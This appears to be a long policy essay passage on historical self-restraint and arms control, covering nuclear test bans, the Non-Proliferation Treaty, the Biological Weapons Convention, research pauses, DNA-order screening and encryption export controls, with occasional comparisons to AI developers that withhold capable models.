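Diplomats in Geneva tried to turn the pause in testing into a permanent ban, but they disagreed about inspections. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union feared spying that might reveal how much it had exaggerated its number of deliverable weapons. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

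The moratorium lasted almost three years. On 1 September 1961, as the Berlin Wall was going up, the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that included a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded. Soviet scientists must have spent months preparing while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later but did not begin a large atmospheric series until April 1962. Neither side had broken a legal duty, but by preparing in secret the Soviet Union gained a lead of half a year in atmospheric testing, and American officials remembered it. The US State Department's *October 1961* records that Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to the secretary of state that month to oppose another "uncontrolled moratorium".

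### Kennedy's halt and the treaty of 1963

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Talks opened in Moscow in mid-July, and the American, British and Soviet governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, eight weeks after his speech. The treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

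Kennedy's halt probably helped by showing that he was serious, but its effect is easy to overstate. Moscow had already agreed to hold the talks, which he announced in the same speech. Both countries had finished big atmospheric test series in 1962, and the Cuban missile crisis that October had frightened both governments. Worldwide fear of radioactive fallout was the pressure that forced governments to negotiate, according to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. The halt also exposed Kennedy to little risk, because American aircraft and sensors could detect a Soviet atmospheric test and he could have resumed testing soon after.

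A nuclear test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris across borders, but instruments abroad register a deep underground test mainly as a tremor, and seismologists of the time could not always tell a small test from an earthquake. The United States therefore insisted on inspections. By early 1963 it wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept two or three. The negotiators had wanted a complete ban, but they left out underground tests and banned those that each side could monitor from its own territory.

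The treaty greatly reduced fallout without slowing the arms race much. The United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 tests after signing, nearly all of them underground. Kennedy had hoped a test ban would keep other countries from getting the bomb, but France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first device in October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

A later halt to testing has lasted much longer than the first. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The 1996 test-ban treaty is still not in force, yet between 1999 and the end of 2025 only North Korea announced a nuclear test. Seismic monitoring is now much better, so a government that tested in secret would probably be caught. The halt also suits the leading powers. The United States and the Soviet Union had carried out more than 1,700 tests between them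 and could use the data in computer simulations, while a newcomer has no such data.

### Giving up plutonium from power stations

The clearest case of one country forgoing a nuclear technology involved reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Power companies hoped to burn the plutonium as new fuel, but governments can also use it in bombs. India showed the danger in May 1974 by exploding a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

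In October 1976 President Ford declared that the United States should not go ahead with commercial reprocessing unless the world could overcome the risk of proliferation. In April 1977 President Carter deferred it indefinitely, hoping that other countries would follow. A nearly complete commercial plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, never opened.

Britain, France and Japan did not give up reprocessing, which all three had committed themselves to before Carter spoke against it. The 1973 oil crisis had also reminded France and Japan how much energy they imported, and they had far less coal and uranium than the United States. Planners expected uranium to run short and wanted plutonium for fast breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. Britain and France also expected to make money by reprocessing other countries' fuel, and foreign utilities, especially Japanese and German ones,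 signed contracts that helped pay for the new British and French plants.

The United States could have put more pressure on Japan, which needed American consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel. Carter's officials negotiated for months in 1977 and then let Japan's pilot plant at Tokai start up. An international study Carter had called for ended in 1980 without persuading the three countries to change course.

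Cost eventually did more than the American example to discourage reprocessing. Uranium stayed cheap, and breeder reactors proved expensive and unreliable. President Reagan lifted the ban on commercial reprocessing in 1981, but no American company built a plant. France still reprocesses, but Britain closed its large plant for modern reactor fuel in 2018 and was left with about 140 tonnes of separated plutonium, including some that belonged to foreign customers. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so by that measure Britain had enough for more than 17,000 bombs.

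Carter's supporters could answer that he was mainly worried about countries that did not yet have reprocessing plants. American officials pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a plant from France, and pressed France to cancel a similar sale to Pakistan. But South Korea gave way in early 1976, before Ford's announcement, and it depended on American troops for its defence. The American policy may have helped persuade France to withdraw from the Pakistani deal in 1978. By then, Pakistan had another route to a bomb, enriching uranium with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

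### The reciprocal cuts of 1991

The most successful unilateral offer came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer.

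Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. These pledges, known together as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, covered thousands of warheads on each side. By contrast, negotiators had needed nine years to finish START, the treaty on long-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991.

Bush had reasons to hurry. A failed coup in Moscow in August had raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, and thousands of small warheads were in republics about to become independent. The United States also had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany once the Soviet army was leaving. Gorbachev wanted to bring the warheads in the republics back to Russia. Each government was giving up weapons that had become a burden, and the other's pledge made giving them up easier to defend at home.

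No treaty required the cuts, and neither side let inspectors count the results. Estimates of the Soviet tactical stock in 1991 range from about 12,000 warheads to more than 20,000, so nobody outside Russia can say exactly what share it destroyed. American estimates in recent years have put the Russian stock at 1,000 to 2,000, which implies a very large reduction. But from 2004 American officials complained that Russia had not kept all its promises about ground-launched weapons, and the State Department later repeated the charge in its compliance reports. Russia denied it. The pledges were political statements, so the two sides had no agreed definition of a breach and no procedure for settling the dispute.

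### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises to accept inspections and never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and share in the technology. The five promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests.

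The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal, but it binds a country without nuclear weapons and its neighbours to the same duty and the same inspections, which unilateral restraint cannot do. About 190 states belong. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not confirm it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections, which it calls safeguards. They work much like an audit. A government declares all its nuclear material and reports each time some of it moves or changes form. Inspectors check these records against what they find, weigh and sample the material, and put seals and cameras on material that should not move. They aim to notice if a "significant quantity" disappears, defined as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the missing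 material could go straight into a weapon, they try to detect the loss within about a month.

Accounting for plutonium is harder in a large plant. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If inspectors could measure that flow only to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities. They therefore need cameras, seals and frequent visits as well as accounts. Even a perfect system might give little warning, because a government that already owns separated plutonium could turn it into a weapon within weeks of expelling the inspectors.

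### Controls on suppliers

India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its 1974 nuclear test did not break it. But the test had used imported equipment, so seven exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on rules for such sales. They included the Soviet Union and France, although France had not yet joined the treaty. The seven became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published common guidelines in 1978. Buyers of listed items would have to accept safeguards on them and promise not to use them for explosives. Suppliers would be especially careful about selling reprocessing and enrichment plants.

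Supplier controls suited nuclear technology because few countries made the equipment and a bomb programme needs large amounts of it. The controls slowed programmes, but buyers found ways around them. Pakistan bought parts individually from companies in countries that did not yet restrict their export, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Supplier countries have also put other interests ahead of the rules. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from their 1992 rule that a buyer must place all its nuclear activities under safeguards.

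### Iraq, North Korea and the limits of inspection

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had passed its inspections for years. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors given much wider powers by the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a research complex that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but those visits had covered only the material Iraq declared, in the buildings it declared. One of Iraq's enrichment methods used giant electromagnets, a technique the United States had developed during the Second World War and later declassified. Export controls aimed at more modern equipment were poorly suited to catch it.

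The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that states can choose to sign. It requires a government to declare much more, including research, uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples, since enrichment and reprocessing leave traces that are hard to clean up. It is in force in about 140 states. A government that wants to hide a programme can still refuse to sign, though refusing attracts suspicion.

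In North Korea, the inspectors did find the problem. The country joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let them in until 1992. Their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea threatened to leave the treaty, then froze its reactor under a 1994 deal with the United States. After the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. This was breakout, a rapid move from compliance to the forbidden capability. The other members had several years' warning, but China and South Korea feared a war or a collapse on their border, and nobody was willing to use enough force to prevent the breakout.

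### Why so few countries have the bomb

Scientists at the wartime Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago warned that many nations would be able to build atomic bombs if they could get the material, according to CERN Courier. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. By 1975 six or seven had them, depending on whether India's single test counts. In 2026 nine countries have them: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

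The forecasts were mostly about which countries could build a bomb, and they may have been right about that. In 2004 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, cited estimates that 40 countries or more had the know-how. Most of those countries have chosen not to build a bomb, and people disagree about why.

Defenders of the treaty point out that every state that acquired the bomb after 1970 did so outside the treaty or, in North Korea's case, after leaving it. But countries that did not want nuclear weapons had little reason to stay out, so some members would have gone without them anyway. Sweden, for example, had largely given up its weapons plans before the treaty took effect. Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry in 1991 by inspecting each other's plants, and joined the treaty only later. This suggests that inspections can matter more than membership, at least between two neighbours that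 mainly fear each other.

Another explanation is that American protection made a bomb unnecessary for West Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States could also threaten to withdraw that protection. In the 1970s and 1980s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their security, to stop work that could lead to a weapon. Alliances can't be the whole explanation, because Britain and France built bombs as American allies, while Sweden and Switzerland gave up the idea without a formal guarantee.

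Cost and difficulty account for much of the delay. A country needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a nuclear weapon, and producing either takes large plants, rare skills and years of work that other governments may notice. But poor countries such as Pakistan and North Korea have built nuclear weapons, so cost alone does not stop a determined government.

The three explanations support one another. Because a bomb is hard to build, inspectors and allies have time to act. Inspections show allies when to act, and protection reduces the number of governments that want a bomb. American restraint seems to have contributed much less. The United States kept thousands of warheads throughout, and its decision to forgo commercial plutonium persuaded few of the countries already committed to plutonium to give it up.

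### Where the limits stand in 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but its members failed to agree on a final document at the 2015 and 2022 review conferences. Iran has put the treaty under particular strain. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants that were under IAEA safeguards, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. It had held each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. The treaty therefore worked more like a pair of voluntary pledges for its last three years.

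In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's central limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, however, he apparently gave no formal answer before the treaty expired. He then rejected the offer. Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026) reports that he called New START badly negotiated and wanted a new treaty instead.

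Trump also wants China to join a treaty to replace New START. China refuses because it has a fraction of the warheads that the United States and Russia have, according to The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026). A cap at the old American and Russian level would let China keep building, while a lower cap would require the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals first. When New START ended, the United States and Russia had reportedly agreed to keep talking.

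## Biological research: a renounced weapon and voluntary moratoria

The largest nuclear powers have cut their arsenals but never given them up. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. The United States had been developing them since the Second World War, mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Nixon declared that it would never use them, would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, poisons that living things produce.

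### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

The announcement followed a six-month review by the National Security Council, which found that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Germs take days to make anyone ill, and a change of wind can carry them back to the army that released them. Nixon said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons (Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em"), so it did not need biological weapons to deter one.

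American planners probably also feared that poorer countries would acquire germ weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb", as the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker suggests in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale, so Tucker thinks Nixon was sending other governments a misleading message that they were hardly worth having.

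The review could still have been right about the United States. A very deadly weapon can add little to an arsenal of thousands of nuclear warheads, but a country without a nuclear bomb might find it extremely valuable. The United States had more to lose from the spread of biological weapons than it could gain by keeping them, so it made sense to play down their value. Anthropic did the opposite with Mythos Preview, advertising the model's abilities while withholding it.

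Nixon was also under political pressure. The Vietnam War was at its height, and critics at home and abroad condemned the American use of Agent Orange and other herbicides. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah, probably from nerve gas. Renouncing germ weapons allowed Nixon to answer some of this criticism while keeping the herbicides and tear gas the army was actually using.

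### From renunciation to treaty

Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together, which would have been much harder because several armies valued their chemical weapons. Nixon supported the British proposal when he renounced biological weapons. In March 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a separate ban, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It took effect in March 1975 and has almost 190 members.

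The renunciation helped the negotiations because the United States no longer had a biological arsenal to protect. Its influence on the Soviet government is less clear, since the Soviets had their own reasons for wanting treaties with the West in those years.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. They may keep dangerous germs to develop vaccines or protective equipment, so whether they comply depends largely on what a laboratory intends to do with the germs. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

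### The Soviet programme

The Soviet government helped to write the convention and then broke it. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian pharmaceutical work but secretly developed weapons. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked with the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. Its founders hoped to use genetic engineering, which Western scientists were just beginning to master.

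In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, among them the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team then visited the city and plotted where the victims had been when the anthrax escaped. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

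Outsiders took thirteen years to establish what had happened at a single plant. Western governments learned the size of the whole programme mainly from defectors, starting with the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Yeltsin ordered an end to the work, and Russia agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. The State Department has since repeatedly accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

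*A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) examines the causes and unintended consequences of Nixon's decision. The renunciation did not reassure the Soviet leadership. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues saw the Americans destroy their stocks and dismiss their researchers, but concluded that the real work had moved somewhere more secret. The Soviet Union might have expanded its programme anyway, since its scientists were promoting the new genetics to the military and its leaders knew that the convention had no inspectors.

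### Why the convention has no inspections

The Soviet Union had always resisted foreign inspectors, and Western governments did not insist on them for a weapon they thought had little military value. Inspection would also have been difficult because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, whereas a nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium to check whether any is missing. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, notes that people working on early controls even considered restrictions on breweries, because brewing equipment can also grow germs.

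Governments that judge from a distance whether a factory makes weapons can make serious mistakes. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, partly because a soil sample seemed to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. The United States never produced convincing evidence that the factory had made weapons. The suspected weapons were chemical, which are usually easier to trace than biological ones.

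After the discoveries of the early 1990s, the members spent more than six years negotiating a legally binding protocol. It would have required governments to declare their most important laboratories and factories, and inspectors would have visited some at random. A member that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would risk exposing drug companies' trade secrets and the details of American defences against germ weapons.

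Supporters replied that occasional visits would at least make cheating riskier and more expensive. The American government also had secret defensive projects to hide. That September the New York Times revealed several, including one that had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Some experts thought the projects came close to breaking the convention. Other countries also objected to the draft. Several developing countries, for example, wanted Western suppliers to relax their export controls in return. But the talks worked by consensus, so the American refusal was enough to end them.

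In 2022 the members set up a working group to try again. The group was due to adopt its final report in December 2025 but could not, according to *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) by CBW Events, a monitoring service that reports on the convention's meetings. At the members' annual meeting that followed, the United States presented a proposal by President Trump to use AI for verification, but CBW Events found many aspects of it unresolved.

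By the second day of the August 2026 session, delegates had formally accepted 90.6% of the words in the draft report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this acceptance is provisional. If the members fail to agree on the whole document, none of them is held to any part of it. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. In August the United States questioned references to "legally binding" verification, and India wanted any verification to apply equally to everyone.

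NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another dispute, over exports. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others want to keep the right to refuse a sale. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the group's remaining five days of negotiation for 7 to 11 December. The group must report to a review conference in 2027, and its chair warned that the decisions might have to wait for the next conference, in 2032, unless the 2027 conference can put them into effect immediately.

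The two new bodies that delegates discussed most in August would review scientific advances and help members cooperate on peaceful biology, but neither would carry out inspections. More than fifty years after the convention took effect, its members are still arguing about whether to negotiate the kind of checks that nuclear inspectors have carried out for decades.

### A broken treaty and a kept promise

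The United States kept its unilateral promise to give up biological weapons, while the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty. This does not show that unilateral promises are more reliable, because the American promise stood alone for little more than five years. The United States joined the convention in 1975, which added a legal duty to Nixon's decision.

The United States also had little reason to go back on its renunciation of biological weapons. It considered them nearly useless to itself, and it kept the nuclear weapons it relied on. The Soviet leadership thought biological weapons were worth having. The two governments behaved differently mainly because of this disagreement about the weapons' value, and Moscow would hardly have kept a unilateral promise any better than it kept to the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had signed.

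American restraint was imperfect. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. Defensive research also preserved some of the danger. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick, though an outside expert panel found that the scientific evidence could not prove it. An AI developer that keeps a withheld model for defensive work has a similar problem, because a single insider could misuse it.

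The convention may still have done a lot of good. CBW Events gives it much of the credit for preventing the spread of biological weapons. Lewis instead argues that few people want to use germ weapons because they are so unpredictable, even though they are easy to make. Both explanations could be true. Most governments that signed had little interest in such weapons, and the convention let them renounce the weapons together. It failed against a government that wanted the weapons badly and could hide them.

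### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research before any government required it. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and cause cancer.

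Few laboratories could do this work in 1974, but any of them could have continued during the pause and published first once it ended. Vermeer quotes Berg as saying that universities and companies everywhere observed the pause. But Berg was judging his own initiative and could not have known what happened in secret laboratories. The Soviet Union was building up Biopreparat at the time, and no outsider could check whether its scientists had stopped.

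In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California. Most were scientists, including five from the Soviet Union, but lawyers, journalists and officials also attended. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter safety rules for riskier work. The most hazardous permitted work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, made these ideas conditions of its grants. A university that broke them could lose its NIH funding. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. They destroyed the results and started again.

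The NIH could not impose its rules on companies that took no federal money. This began to matter when biologists competed to produce human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team working with natural human genes needed a laboratory of the highest security, and in 1978 it had to fly to a former germ warfare centre in England to use one. Genentech, a young company in California, assembled its insulin gene from chemicals, which the rules did not restrict, and won the race. Genentech was not reckless, but the Harvard team had lost time to rules that its competitor could avoid.

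The NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, after experiments had shown that the risks were smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared. The voluntary pause had covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months. Scientists could expect to resume the work with better protection from accidents and public anger.

A later appeal for restraint in genetics worked less well. In 2015 leading scientists called for a halt to editing human embryos to produce children, because the changes would pass to later generations. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. His work had broken Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer points out that other researchers knew about the project but did not stop it. The technique had become cheap and widely available, so scientists could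 no longer rely on agreement among a few leading laboratories.

### Two pauses in influenza research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The researchers wanted to learn whether the virus could start a pandemic, but many people feared that there would be an accident or that someone would copy the work. An American advisory board asked the teams to leave the details out of their papers.

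In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause, which they extended to a year. The signatories ran many of the leading laboratories in the field, so few outsiders could easily have taken advantage of the pause. Other laboratories were free to continue, but they would have needed expensive safety equipment and had trouble publishing their results.

The NIH had paid for both studies and could refuse to fund more. The Dutch government used export controls to require Fouchier to get a licence before he sent his paper to an American journal. The advisory board dropped its objection to full publication after it saw revised papers, and both appeared in full in 2012. The researchers ended their pause in January 2013, though those with American funding had to wait for new review rules.

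The White House began the next pause in October 2014, after several alarming accidents at federal laboratories that year, including one in which staff may have been exposed to live anthrax. It stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza and two dangerous coronaviruses deadlier or more contagious, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The NIH halted 21 projects and later allowed 10 of them to continue.

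A government funder can easily enforce this kind of pause on the scientists it pays, but it cannot enforce one on privately funded work or foreign governments. People can also disagree about which experiments a pause covers. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover a project on bat coronaviruses, part of which was carried out at a laboratory in Wuhan. Critics have disputed that decision since the Covid-19 pandemic.

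The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a federal panel began to review risky proposals before they could receive funding. The panel saw only a handful of projects in the following years, because funding agencies decided which ones to refer. In 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, due to take effect in May 2025.

President Trump replaced it that same week. He ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous experiments of this kind in China and certain other countries, and to suspend them in the United States until the government had written a new policy. He also asked for a plan to cover research done without federal money, which none of the earlier rules had covered. The government missed the order's 120-day deadline for the new policy.

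### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists urged the world not to create mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet build. Many of the molecules in living things have two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that its natural enemies might be unable to eat it. If it escaped, it could spread through people, animals and plants, and nobody would have a reliable way to stop it.

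Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her research on them. The group asked funders not to support efforts to create mirror cells, while still allowing work on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. Some chemists still worried that restrictions would spread to this work.

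The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need a large, expensive effort. A small laboratory could not easily make one without outside funding, so funders have more power than they had over recombinant DNA. A government could still fund the work itself, but a mirror bacterium would be a very poor weapon because it might kill that country's own people. There is also little profit in making one.

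This restraint has been easy to keep up so far because Adamala and her colleagues acted before anyone had built a business on mirror bacteria or feared that a rival was about to create them. It has not yet been tested under the conditions AI developers face, where a dangerous capability may be months away and worth billions of dollars.

### Companies that screen DNA orders

The closest parallel to an AI company that restrains itself is a company that sells synthetic DNA. Researchers order genes online, and the company makes them chemically and mails them. Most orders are harmless, but a few could help someone recreate a dangerous virus or toxin. In 2006 a Guardian journalist had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to his home, which showed how little some companies checked their orders.

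A company that screens its orders compares each one with the genes of known dangerous organisms. If software finds a close match, an expert reviews the order and may ask the customer to explain it. The company also checks whether the customer is a real institution with a plausible reason to buy. It keeps records and can refuse the sale or tell the authorities.

In 2009 several large companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders and customers. Competition had almost produced a weaker standard, as two of the companies had proposed a faster and cheaper method that compared orders with a fixed list and needed no expert review. Other companies objected, and the consortium's rules kept expert review. No law required this, but large pharmaceutical firms and government laboratories preferred suppliers they could trust.

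Screening costs a company little at first, but it takes a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. Suppose that software flags one order in 50 and an expert spends $30 worth of time on each flagged order. That averages 60 cents per order, or 0.6% of a $100 sale. If competition pushes the price down to $10 and the expert's time costs the same, screening takes 6%. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge less, deliver sooner and avoid asking good customers awkward questions.

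The consortium has long claimed that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Outsiders have no good way to check this figure, and it is a poor measure of safety even if it is correct. Nearly all customers are legitimate, so careful companies can handle four fifths of the market while a dangerous buyer goes to one of the others. Some dangerous buyers would still give up or attract attention while looking for a willing seller.

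Screening can also miss dangerous orders. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 supplied the material. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. Before publishing, the team privately warned the software's makers and helped them improve it.

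A DNA synthesis company resembles the developer of a closed AI model, because it sees each request and can refuse it. Neither loses many sales by refusing. Few of Anthropic's customers, for example, notice its filters against biological weapons. Both can lose control when customers are able to make DNA or run a model themselves. Some laboratories now have benchtop machines that print short pieces of DNA, and unless the manufacturer builds in screening, the owner can use the machine as freely as an open-weight model.

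Governments have begun to support the companies that screen, though mostly without binding their competitors.

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Must every seller screen? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 framework told researchers with federal money to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one | No |
| United Kingdom | The government published guidance for sellers and buyers in October 2024 | No, the guidance is voluntary |
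| European Union | The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that includes screening duties | Only once the European Parliament and member governments adopt the duties |

The American framework would give sellers a reason to screen, because those that refused would lose a large group of customers. In the two-developer game, this raises the payoff from restraint and lowers the payoff from racing. The framework would not reach a seller whose customers are all private or foreign, and a company that wanted to avoid questions could choose to serve only those customers. Several companies that already screen have supported bills in Congress to make screening compulsory for everyone, which would also stop competitors from saving money by not screening.

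## Cyber tools: export controls, disclosure rules and promises between states

Unlike synthetic DNA, software doesn't have to be manufactured or shipped. Anyone who gets hold of a program that breaks into computers can copy it in seconds at no cost, and the original owner may never notice.

Attackers and defenders also need the same knowledge of a program's flaws. A ban on looking for flaws would mainly stop the people who report them, since criminals would ignore it.

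Outsiders also cannot see who has such a tool. An enrichment plant is a large building full of unusual equipment, but a government's whole stock of hacking tools might fit on a memory stick. An inspector who searched a hundred computers and found nothing would learn very little. Governments have tried to restrict these tools anyway, first through export controls and later through promises to one another.

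### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Few people outside government needed it until the 1970s, when businesses began sending money and records between computers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let strangers communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, feared that its targets would adopt such methods.

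According to Vermeer, the NSA tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding encryption research. It then warned an engineers' association that a symposium on the subject would break arms export rules. The press accused the agency of harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA tried talking to academics instead, and they agreed to let it review some research for national security risks, within limits. Like the physicists of 1940, they accepted some restraint once someone consulted them.

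This consensus broke down as the internet grew. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies could sell it at home but generally had to weaken the versions they sold abroad. In the 1990s the exported versions usually had 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and in 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke one in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, so the 128-bit keys available to Americans were 2^88 times as hard to break this way.

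US export controls didn't stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote a free encryption program called PGP, which soon reached other countries through the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. His supporters also printed the code in a book, which the export rules didn't cover, so that people overseas could scan it into a computer.

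In 1996 a committee of the National Academies concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The same year, a federal judge in California ruled that the Constitution protects program code as speech. The Clinton administration lifted most of the export restrictions in January 2000.

Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, although the determined users the NSA worried about most could still get it. The delay may have helped the agency, but only people with access to its secrets could judge that. The harm is easier to see. American companies lost sales to foreign competitors without such limits. Engineers had also built the weak encryption allowed for export into common standards, and some systems still accepted it in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit it.

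### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

Exporters have less reason to fear foreign competitors if many countries adopt the same controls. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, about 40 countries agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each applies the lists through its own export laws. The arrangement isn't a treaty, and neither China nor Israel belongs to it.

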